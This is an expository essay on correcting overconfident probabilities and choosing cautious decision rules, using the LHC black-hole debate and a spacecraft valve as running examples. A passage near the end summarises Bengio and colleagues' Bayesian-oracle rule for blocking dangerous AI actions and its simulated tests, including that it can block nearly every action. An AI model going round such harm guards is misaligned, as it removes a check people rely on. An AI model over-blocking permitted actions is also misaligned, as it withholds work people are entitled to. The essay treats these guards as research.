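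The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a dangerous black hole. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three successive arguments against this danger. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped. If both arguments failed, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

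Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers part of the risk that the earlier ones are wrong, but they still thought the report should not settle the question. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, εq would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if ε were only 1 in 10,000, q would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. The LHC has since run for years without such a disaster, but that was the likely outcome whether the risk was 1 in 10 million or far smaller.

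*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A probability that small is effectively zero in the formula, so the answer depends entirely on ε and q.

### Guessed inputs

The main objection is that ε and q are themselves guesses. The valve's corrected probability varies widely with them:

| ε | q | Corrected probability for the valve | Decision |
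|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | Repair it before the instrument |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Break-even |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | Leave it alone |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | Leave it alone |

The last row uses the values from the example of the catastrophe report, which would double the valve's calculated risk without changing the decision.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguing by assigning a non-trivial probability to an implausible claim, offering little new evidence for it, and relying on the high stakes instead. It holds that such claims need extensive argument. The objection applies more strongly to the collider than to the valve. Defective valves are common, and the operators gave a defect even odds before they ran the checks, but nobody had a comparable reason to expect a collider to destroy the Earth.

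Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to find accurate values for ε and q. They instead ask how small εq would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and then whether anyone can defend a value that small. These questions are easier to answer than what ε is exactly. For the valve, εq would have to be below 0.001. If q is 0.5, the operators should leave the valve alone only if they can defend an ε below 1 in 500. To keep the instrument ahead of the valve on the repair list, they need an ε below about 1 in 170.

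*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, adds that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Operators who refuse to guess ε still have to decide about the valve, and if they use the original figure, they in effect set ε to zero.

A second objection is that the formula could rule out almost any action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not help with machines, which usually have a plausible way to fail. If fifty other parts of the probe each had a calculated risk of one in a million and a loss of 1,000 units, the same ε and q would give each an expected loss of 5, and the operators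 would have no basis for choosing which to repair. They need a separate ε for each part, based on how well they tested it and how familiar its design is.

The operators can also reduce ε, the chance that the analysis is wrong. If a second team analyses the valve by a different method, also with a 1 in 100 chance of error, and the two errors are independent, the chance that both analyses are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The valve's risk is then about 0.00005, and the operators can leave it alone. But two teams that use the same sensor data may make the same mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a "red team" whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

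They also apply their argument to itself, concluding that even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk should still rise to about one in 10 million. For the valve, the same doubt lowers the corrected probability from 0.005 to 0.0005, below the repair threshold. The repair is worthwhile only if the operators give the correction at least a 20 per cent chance of being right.

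### Giving the evidence less weight

Tempering reduces the influence of the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the posterior equals the prior when η = 0. Statisticians call η the learning rate and the result a generalised posterior. For the valve, the odds after twenty passes become 2^(20η) to 1.

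| η | Odds that the valve is sound | Probability of a defect | Expected loss if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.00000095 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.00098 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 256 to 1 | 0.0039 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 32 to 1 | 0.030 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 500 |

Any η below about 0.5 makes the repair worthwhile, and any η below about 0.42 puts the valve ahead of the instrument, if the other two probabilities stay the same. An η of 0.25 makes twenty checks count as five, which is right if the checks are that dependent on each other. If they are independent, the operators discard three quarters of their evidence and need forty passes instead of ten to justify leaving the valve alone.

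Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give a justification that does not require a correct model. The analyst chooses a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data. The posterior is then the distribution ν that minimises

average loss under ν + D(ν‖prior)

The second term is the relative entropy, which penalises moving far from the prior. The solution is proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(−loss). A loss of −log(likelihood) gives Bayes' rule, and a loss of −η log(likelihood) gives the tempered version. Bissiri and colleagues show that relative entropy is the penalty needed for coherence, meaning that the analyst reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive together or one at a time. But coherence does not determine the scale of the loss, so the analyst still has to choose η.

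A fixed η delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it. For the worn valve described earlier, η = 0.25 raises the calculated probability of a defect after 200 checks from about two in a million to about 3.5%, so the operators repair it. But after 2,000 checks with the same pass rate, even the tempered probability is far below one in a billion.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, avoid this by lowering η as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would fit the model, and condition on the two being close instead of identical. If the distance between them, measured by relative entropy, has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

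η = 1/(1 + n/α)

This is equivalent to reducing the sample size from n to n/(1 + n/α), which never exceeds α, so the posterior stops concentrating even as more data arrive.

They illustrate this by testing whether a coin is fair. They allow for corruption that shifts the proportion of heads by about 0.02, which gives α = 1,250. If 51 per cent of the recorded tosses are heads, the standard posterior eventually rejects a fair coin, while theirs continues to favour it. Both reject it if the figure is 56 per cent.

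For the valve, suppose the operators expect their model to be about as wrong as it is for a worn valve, which is a relative entropy of 0.061. Then α is about 16, and after twenty passes η is 0.45. The probability of a defect is about 0.0019, so the repair is worthwhile, although the operators would still use the instrument first. After 26 passes in a row, the probability falls below the repair threshold. If α were below about 10, no number of passes could justify leaving the valve alone.

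### Choosing the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen learn η from the data with SafeBayes, which scores each value by how well the posterior from the earlier observations predicts the next one. In their curve-fitting example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and the predictions improved greatly.

SafeBayes would not help the probe's operators. A pass is more likely if the valve is sound, so an unbroken run of passes is best predicted by the η that raises the probability of "sound" fastest, and SafeBayes would choose the highest η available. Grünwald and van Ommen note that it selects an η well below 1 only when the standard posterior is not concentrated. The valve's posterior is dangerous because it is concentrated, so SafeBayes would not correct it.

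Another common test, the posterior predictive check, compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard Gaussian linear model, this check cannot distinguish one η from another.

More useful information would have to come from outside the twenty checks. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes choosing the learning rate η that performs best on calibration data separate from the training data. The operators could take valves in known condition, run twenty checks on each with the same type of sensor, and see how much the later checks add to the earlier ones. But if the sensors stick on only one valve in 1,000, testing a few dozen valves would probably not reveal the problem.

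Most calibration methods are designed to give correct coverage, which means that a 95 per cent range should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. In the earlier example, where readings scatter three times as widely as the model assumes, setting η = 1/9 achieves this and also raises the calculated risk from about 3 in 10 million to the correct figure of about 1 in 20. But *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) explains that a single η can match the actual uncertainty about several quantities only if, in effect, the model's uncertainty is wrong by the same factor in every direction.

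The choice of η matters a great deal. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) took an η calibrated by an existing method and multiplied it by factors from 0.25 to 4. Smaller values gave wide, cautious ranges, and larger ones gave ranges that missed the true value much more often than stated. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for η. In one important version, the result is never higher than the value from an established method, so it tends to be cautious. Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, change the loss function so that no tuning is needed, but their method is not coherent in Bissiri and colleagues' sense. The valve decision depends on a tail probability of about 0.001, and correct coverage at 95 per cent is weak evidence that such a small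 probability is right.

A tempered figure may not be a probability that can be multiplied by a loss. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a generalised posterior is an ordinary conditional belief only if it matches Bayes' rule under some probability model. Otherwise it is a rule for choosing actions at random in proportion to how well they fit, and its weights are not degrees of belief.

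The valve example passes this test. With η = 0.25, the operators get the same odds as they would from Bayes' rule with less informative checks, which a sound valve passes about 67 per cent of the time and a defective one about 56 per cent. They can then judge whether those pass rates are believable. In more complicated problems, there may be no model that gives the tempered posterior under Bayes' rule, and the case for using that posterior to calculate expected losses is then weaker.

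### Using the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference is used when an assessor cannot fully justify a prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

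Suppose the probe's valve has worked twenty times and needs to work once more. Its operators assume only that they can be fairly sure its failure probability is below the repair threshold. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90 per cent of its weight at 0.001 and the other 10 per cent at about 0.05. The second value is about 0.05 because a much higher failure probability would be hard to reconcile with twenty successes, and a lower one would make failure on the next use less likely. After the twenty successes, this prior gives a probability of 0.0029 that the valve fails next time, which is high enough to make the repair worthwhile.

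The operators might be able to justify stronger assumptions. If they are 90 per cent sure that the valve can never fail, and assign a 5 per cent chance to a failure probability between 0 and 0.001, the worst case falls to 0.00098, just below the threshold.

The claim that something can never fail is more common for software, which does not wear out. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) calls a program perfect if it will never fail in a given environment, however long it runs. The paper argues that, for a very simple program, a claim of perfection may be easier to defend than a claim of one failure in a billion uses, because engineers can support the claim of perfection by examining the design.

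Their theorem shows how much failure-free testing adds to such a claim. The assessor starts with a probability θ that the program is perfect and a probability x that it fails on at least a proportion y of uses. After n uses without failure, the lowest probability of perfection consistent with those beliefs is

θ* = θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

Passing the tests is the weakest evidence of perfection when an imperfect program is most likely to pass them too. The worst prior therefore makes each possible failure probability as small as the stated beliefs allow. It puts weight x exactly at y and the remaining 1 − x − θ just above zero, where a program fails so rarely that testing cannot distinguish it from a perfect one.

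With θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the probability of perfection is 0.929 after 1,000 failure-free uses and 0.947 after 10,000. It never exceeds θ/(1 − x), about 0.9474, however long testing continues.

Zhao and colleagues considered this too pessimistic to be useful, so they excluded priors that they thought no reasonable assessor would hold, such as those with a lump of probability at a single failure rate. With a smooth, single-peaked prior from a standard family, 10,000 failure-free uses raise the probability of perfection to at least 0.993. The data and the stated beliefs are the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from excluding those priors.

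A probability of perfection can also help with backup systems, where two programs may fail on the same inputs. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes a result for pairs in which the second program is simple enough that it could be perfect. The probability that both fail is at most the first program's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect, if the first failing and the second being imperfect are independent once those two probabilities are known. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the first program's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and 95 per cent sure that the second's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits and adding the two 5 per cent doubts, the assessor can be at least 90 per cent sure that the pair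 fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses.

The worst-case prior depends on the question. In the perfection theorem, it gives some weight to failure probabilities barely above zero. These would disprove a claim of perfection but hardly matter for a valve that has to work only once more. Salako and Muhammad therefore call this kind of conservatism relative, not absolute, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

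They also calculate how many failure-free tests an assessor needs for a 99 per cent probability that a program will handle its next 46 uses without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 are enough. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires 46,861.

The guarantee can also fail once failures occur. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined assumptions that others had used for paired programs. Predictions based on these assumptions stayed conservative as long as no failures occurred, but could become optimistic after some patterns of failure. In one case, failures of the ordinary program led to certainty that the pair as a whole was perfect.

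### What each rule needs and repairs

The rules correct different errors, and the operators would have to supply different information for each. The model-error formula needs ε and q, tempering needs η or α, and conservative inference needs a few beliefs the operators can defend and a model of how the tests work.

| Why the probability is too low | Model-error formula | Tempering | Conservative inference |
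|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent checks | Yes, if ε and q allow for them | Yes, if η matches the dependence | Only in versions that model it |
| A model that leaves out the truth | Yes, if ε and q are large enough | Partly, by limiting confidence in the closest hypothesis | Not if the model of the tests is wrong |
| A prior of zero | Yes | No | Yes, if the stated beliefs leave room for the possibility |
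| A short record and an overconfident prior | Yes, if ε and q allow for them | No | Yes |
| An approximation that drops a small risk | Yes, as a calculation error | Partly, by widening the curve | No |

Tempering cannot correct the prior, because it moves the posterior back towards the prior. With the earlier beta prior (a = 0.001, b = 1), η = 0.25 only raises the failure probability after twenty successes from about 0.00005 to 0.00017. Even η = 0, which discards the record, leaves the probability just below 0.001.

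Basic conservative inference assumes independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated. Conservative inference counts failures from any cause, including unlisted ones, but only if future use resembles past use. For example, a valve that has worked twenty times in warm conditions may still seize in the cold.

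The model-error formula covers the widest range of errors because ε and q can stand for anything, but operators get the least help from it in finding their values. They can combine it with another rule as long as they do not count the same doubt twice. If they have already tempered the valve's risk to 0.030 because the checks are dependent, ε should cover only other errors, such as an overlooked way of failing. Adding ε = 0.01 and q = 0.5 then raises the risk only to 0.035, and the valve is still the first part to repair.

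## Rules that guard against the worst case

Operators who distrust a failure probability of one in a million can keep the posterior and change the criterion they use to choose between plans, so that a plan's worst results count for more than its average.

The most extreme criterion, maximin, ranks each plan by its worst possible outcome. For the probe, the worst outcome is that every unrepaired part fails. The total loss, including the two repairs, would then be 1,002 units if the operators repaired the antenna drive and the instrument, 102 if they repaired the valve and the instrument, and 12 if they repaired the valve and the antenna drive. Operators following maximin would therefore repair the valve and the antenna drive whether the valve's failure probability was one in a million or one in a trillion, and no number of successful checks could change their choice. *Econometrics For Decision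 Making* (2019) makes the same criticism of maximin in randomised trials of treatments, where anyone who follows it ignores the data, whatever the results.

Most of the alternatives start from the posterior and limit how far the worst case may depart from it.

### A set of probabilities instead of one

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) describes a decision-maker who considers a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them. In terms of losses, the operators would judge each plan by its highest expected loss. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximization, and if the set contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

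Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Most are standard, such as that the ranking of actions is complete and transitive. But they weaken the usual independence axiom, which says that a preference between two actions should not change when both are mixed with any third one. They require this only when the third action has the same result in every state of the world. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that someone indifferent between two actions likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on red and a bet on black may seem equally good, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

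Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as though they had such a set of distributions, and their preferences determine which set. The theorem does not establish which set the operators ought to have.

One common choice is ε-contamination. The set contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the operators' posterior and Q can be any distribution at all. The worst Q for an unrepaired valve makes its failure certain, so the highest expected loss is

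(1 − ε) × 0.001 + ε × 1,000

This exceeds the cost of the repair once ε is above about 0.001. If the two repairs compete for resources, the valve repair takes priority over the instrument repair once ε is above about 0.003. The formula is the model-error formula with q set to 1. The operators therefore no longer need to estimate q, but they have to assume that the valve is certain to fail if their model is wrong.

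Because Q can be any distribution, ε-contamination also covers failures that the original model gives zero probability, unlike the set of distributions in Nishimura and Ozaki's model.

### Limiting the distance from the model

If Q can be any distribution, a decision-maker has to plan for distributions that the evidence has practically ruled out. Using an idea from control engineering, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent consider only distributions close to the original model, as measured by relative entropy. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates this approach to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

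QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture, sets out two versions. With constraint preferences, the decision-maker considers every distribution within a fixed relative entropy of the baseline. Raising the valve's failure probability from one in a million to the repair threshold of 0.001 requires a relative entropy of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

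where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The operators should therefore repair the valve if they allow for distributions more than 0.006 nats away. This is a short distance, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55 per cent of the time.

If the posterior were one in a trillion, the distance would still be only about 0.02 nats. It depends on the logarithm of the change, multiplied by the new probability of 0.001, so making the posterior a million times smaller only about triples the distance. The rule therefore protects well against a posterior that is far too small. But if the model gives failure a probability of zero because it is missing a hypothesis, the relative entropy is infinite, so no limit is wide enough to include the new probability and the rule offers no protection.

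With multiplier preferences, there is no fixed limit, but every nat of distance counts as a cost of θ units against the worst case. A lower θ means less trust in the model. Leaving the valve alone is then as bad as a certain loss of

θ × ln(1 − p + p × e^(L/θ))

| θ | Equivalent certain loss if left alone | Failure probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0000027 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.00015 |
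| 110 | 0.97 | 0.0088 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| 75 | 36 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 309 | 0.998 |

The operators should repair the valve if θ is below about 110, and put it ahead of the instrument if θ is below about 96. Lowering θ from 100 to 50 makes the valve's failure almost certain in the worst case, so a careless choice of θ could turn the rule into maximin. The operators can guard against this by checking each worst case against the record. If the valve has worked twenty times, a failure probability of 0.022 per use is plausible, because such a valve would have a 64 per cent chance of that record, but a failure probability of 0.38 would make the record almost impossible.

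QuantEcon points out that the same formula describes someone who fully trusts the posterior but dislikes large losses more strongly. An observer who saw the operators repair the valve could not tell which motive they had.

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent separate doubt about the prior from doubt about the likelihood. Their earlier work was about misspecified models, but they show that, in their framework, the axioms other theorists based on it express doubt about the prior. To reach a failure probability of 0.001 for the valve after twenty passes by changing only the prior, the operators would have had to start out 99.9 per cent sure that it was defective. If they change the likelihood instead, a 1 in 87,000 chance that the sensor is stuck is enough. Operators who guard only against a wrong prior could easily overlook the more serious danger of a wrong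 likelihood.

### The average of the worst cases

Financial risk managers often use value at risk, a loss that the actual loss exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability. For the valve, value at risk is zero at any level up to about 99.9999 per cent, because the valve almost never fails. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes the losses beyond that point. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that also works for all-or-nothing losses. With α as the level, it is

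CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

For the valve, the minimum is at t = 0 as long as p is below 1 − α, so CVaR is pL/(1 − α). CVaR is 0.1 units at the 99 per cent level. At 99.9 per cent it is 1 unit, which equals the cost of the repair, so any higher level justifies the repair.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains that CVaR is also a worst-case expected loss, the highest possible when no outcome's probability can increase by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). For this reason, engineers who train automated systems by trial and error use CVaR to guard against modelling errors, according to *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

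At 99.9 per cent, the factor is 1,000, which is exactly the ratio of the valve's threshold to its posterior. But the same factor applies to the other parts, and at that level the instrument is already certain to fail in the worst case. The valve displaces the instrument only above 99.99 per cent.

Averaging CVaR with the expected loss gives a less extreme rule. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that this average is itself a worst case over a restricted set of distributions. If the operators give a tenth of the weight to CVaR at 99.99 per cent, leaving the valve alone counts as a loss of 1.0009 units, just enough to justify the repair.

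### Minimax regret

An action's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available action would have given in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Leaving the valve alone has a regret of 999 if it is going to fail, while repairing it has a regret of 1 if it is going to last. Operators who follow this rule therefore repair the valve, whatever its posterior probability of failure.

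*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. They differ when precautions are expensive. If the repair cost 600 units, it would be the right choice under maximin, because 600 is less than the 1,000 units lost in a failure. But an unnecessary repair would have a regret of 600 and a missed fault a regret of only 400, so the right choice under minimax regret would be to leave the valve alone. In a simple choice like this one, minimax regret supports any repair that costs less than half the loss and rules out any that costs more, even if the valve has a 90 per cent chance of failing.

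Minimax regret can take account of evidence if the operators choose a policy before they see the results. Suppose they trust their pass rates of 80 and 40 per cent and must decide in advance how many of the twenty checks the valve has to pass to be left alone. Requiring 16 passes minimises the largest average regret. They then have a 37 per cent chance of repairing a sound valve, for an average regret of 0.37, and a 1 in 3,150 chance of leaving a defective one, for an average regret of 0.32. They would leave alone a valve that passed all twenty checks, whereas under maximin they would repair it whatever the results. *Econometrics For Decision Making* gives a similar reason for preferring minimax regret in trials, where it usually comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result. But the valve policy depends on the same pass rates as the posterior, and a stuck sensor would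 mislead the operators just as badly.

A common objection to minimizing maximum regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the operators, who would reject the repair costing 600, could also bypass the valve at a cost of 100 if it is defective and 900 if it is sound. Leaving a defective valve alone would then have a regret of 900 instead of 400. The bypass also has a maximum regret of 900, while the repair's is still 600, so the operators would now choose the repair.

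*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that the economist Jörg Stoye has derived minimax regret from eight axioms, which include weaker limits on how extra options can affect the decision. For example, if in every scenario at least one existing option is as good as the new one, adding the new option cannot change the decision unless the decision-maker selects it. The bypass does not meet that condition because it is the cheapest option if the valve is defective. *Econometrics For Decision Making* answers the objection by pointing out that, when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some.

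A fall in the posterior itself affects the rules very differently, as this table for a single repair shows. The result for minimax regret assumes that the operators apply the rule after the checks and still regard failure as possible.

| Rule | Posterior one in a million | Posterior one in a trillion | Posterior zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| ε-contamination | Repair if ε > 0.001 | Repair if ε > 0.001 | Repair if ε > 0.001 |
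| Relative-entropy limit | Repair if above 0.006 nats | Repair if above 0.02 nats | Leave |
| Relative-entropy penalty | Repair if θ < 110 | Repair if θ < 42 | Leave |
| CVaR | Repair if α > 99.9% | Repair if α > 99.9999999% | Leave |
| Minimax regret | Repair | Repair | Repair |

Twenty extra passes through a stuck sensor would lower the posterior probability from one in a million to about one in a trillion. This makes no difference with ε-contamination and a moderate difference with relative entropy. CVaR is a poor defence against evidence counted more than once, because operators would have to raise its level to one that nobody would have chosen in advance.

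### A cautious hypothesis that is still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for blocking dangerous actions by AI systems. It compares the rule to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm could be a mistake if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate would be safe, but some members are more credible than others, so the rule takes the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

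The decision-maker ranks theories from most to least probable and lists the plausible ones. A theory is on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. As long as the true theory is listed, the highest estimate of harm from any listed theory is never below the true probability of harm. The proof relies on misleading evidence being rare enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. The data do not have to be independent.

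Suppose the valve's operators want the guarantee to hold with 99.9 per cent probability, so δ is 0.001. Each hypothesis had a prior of 0.5, so α must be below 0.0005. After twenty passes, "defective" has a posterior of about one in a million and is no longer on the list, so the operators leave the valve alone. If they add the 1 in 100 chance that the sensor is stuck, the hypothesis that the sensor is stuck and the valve is defective has a posterior of about 0.32. It stays on the list, so the highest estimate of harm is 1 and the operators repair the valve.

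The guarantee therefore requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. It would not help in the case of the worn valve, where both hypotheses are wrong. The operators must also calculate the posteriors accurately and specify what counts as harm.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent data, which is to multiply each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and rely on the theory with the largest product. With enough data, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem gives no figure for how much is enough. In the valve example, the rule is very sensitive to the failure probability of a sound valve. If a sound valve never fails, its product is zero, so the operators rely on "defective" and repair the valve. If a sound valve has even a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, its product is about ten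 times as large as that of "defective", and they leave the valve alone.

They tested both rules in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 turns. An agent learned which options gave high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the rule for dependent data blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to averaging the probability of harm over the posterior, and sometimes worse on both rewards and deaths.

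The game does not test the situation that makes the valve dangerous, because the true theory was always among those the agent considered and the agent's prior matched the way the game was set up. Both conditions favored simple averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some theory that fits the data may always predict harm from a harmless action.

### Repairing everything

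The main objection to all these rules is that they are too cautious. Like the model-error formula, they could justify repairing almost every part of a machine, and the operators would soon run out of resources.

How serious this is depends on whether the operators apply the rule to each part or to the whole machine. A machine might have 10,000 parts like the valve, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, a loss of 1,000 units if it fails and a repair cost of 1 unit. Leaving all of them alone has an expected loss of 10 units, and repairing all of them costs 10,000. If the operators calculate CVaR for each part at a level of 99.95 per cent, they get 2 units per part, so they repair every one. If they calculate it for the total loss at the same level, they get only about 1,100 units for leaving everything alone, because most of the worst 1 in 2,000 machines have a single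 failure, so they repair nothing.

Applying ε-contamination to the total loss does not solve the problem if the losses add up. With ε at 0.01, all 10,000 parts fail together in the worst distribution, which adds 100,000 units to the highest expected loss of repairing nothing, so the operators repair everything. But if the first failure destroys the machine and the total loss cannot exceed 1,000 units, the highest expected loss of repairing nothing is only about 20 units.

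The operators may also have to choose between two catastrophic risks. Suppose an antenna drive failure would cost 1,000 units, as a valve failure would, and there are resources for only one repair. The worst case is a loss of 1,001 units whichever part they repair, so maximin ranks the two repairs equally, although the antenna drive is about 40,000 times more likely to fail. Minimax regret also ranks them equally. ε-contamination and CVaR still use the posterior, so they favor repairing the antenna drive. This is a strong reason to prefer them when resources are scarce.

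### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Worst-case rules and the ordinary expected-loss rule also let someone make any precaution look worthwhile by describing a large enough disaster. If a failure with a probability of one in a trillion would cause a loss of 10 trillion units, its expected loss is 10 units, and it takes priority over every part of the probe.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives an example of the same problem for gains. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save a life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Under expected value theory, the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states a version for losses, in which for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme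 disaster is even worse.

The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended it. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* summarises their arguments. Smith compares decision theory to carpentry, where a board 2 millimetres off the planned width of 10.5 centimetres serves just as well. He thinks every practical standard must have some such tolerance. Monton argues that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make their life go badly, even if its average result is excellent. He also argues that people cannot assign precise probabilities to the vast number of remote possibilities, and that important decisions should not depend on tiny adjustments to such figures.

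Monton's own cut-off, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, would not change the decision about the valve. Monton derives it from being willing to pay about $50 for a famous gamble with an infinite expected payoff. The valve's calculated risk is more than a billion times greater, so the operators would need a much higher cut-off to ignore it. At the current loss, they already leave the valve alone without using a cut-off.

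Any cut-off below which probabilities are ignored has awkward consequences. A driver could divide the risk of an accident on a journey into a separate risk for each inch of road, and then ignore every one. Small probabilities can also add up across people. Rethink Priorities describes an example in which an asteroid threatens all life and a billion people could each launch a missile with a 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches a missile, even though a billion independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of success.

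*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) considers a better version called tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either extreme, except to break ties. The driver can no longer make the risk disappear by dividing it up, because all the accidents are grouped at the bad end. But tail discounting gives strange results near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, the operators would rather accept a risk just below 1 in 100,000 of losing a billion units than a risk just above it of losing one unit.

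In a doctoral thesis, Kosonen (2022) examines several versions of discounting and finds problems with each. One problem is that people who ignore small probabilities may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that look acceptable one at a time but leave them worse off for certain. Such trades exploit the predictable way these people can change their minds. For example, suppose a storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the probe and, if it hits, would give the valve a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Operators who ignore risks below 1 in 100,000 would accept a trivial payment to give up free protection against this failure, but would pay to get it back if the storm came.

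### The cost of rejecting fanaticism

The strongest arguments against ignoring tiny probabilities do not assume that people should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems well worth the small extra risk. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

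They prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, every exchange in the series is worth making, so a tiny chance of an enormous gain is better than any certain good. Under a timid theory, some exchange is not worth making, however much the payoff increases and however little the probability falls. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

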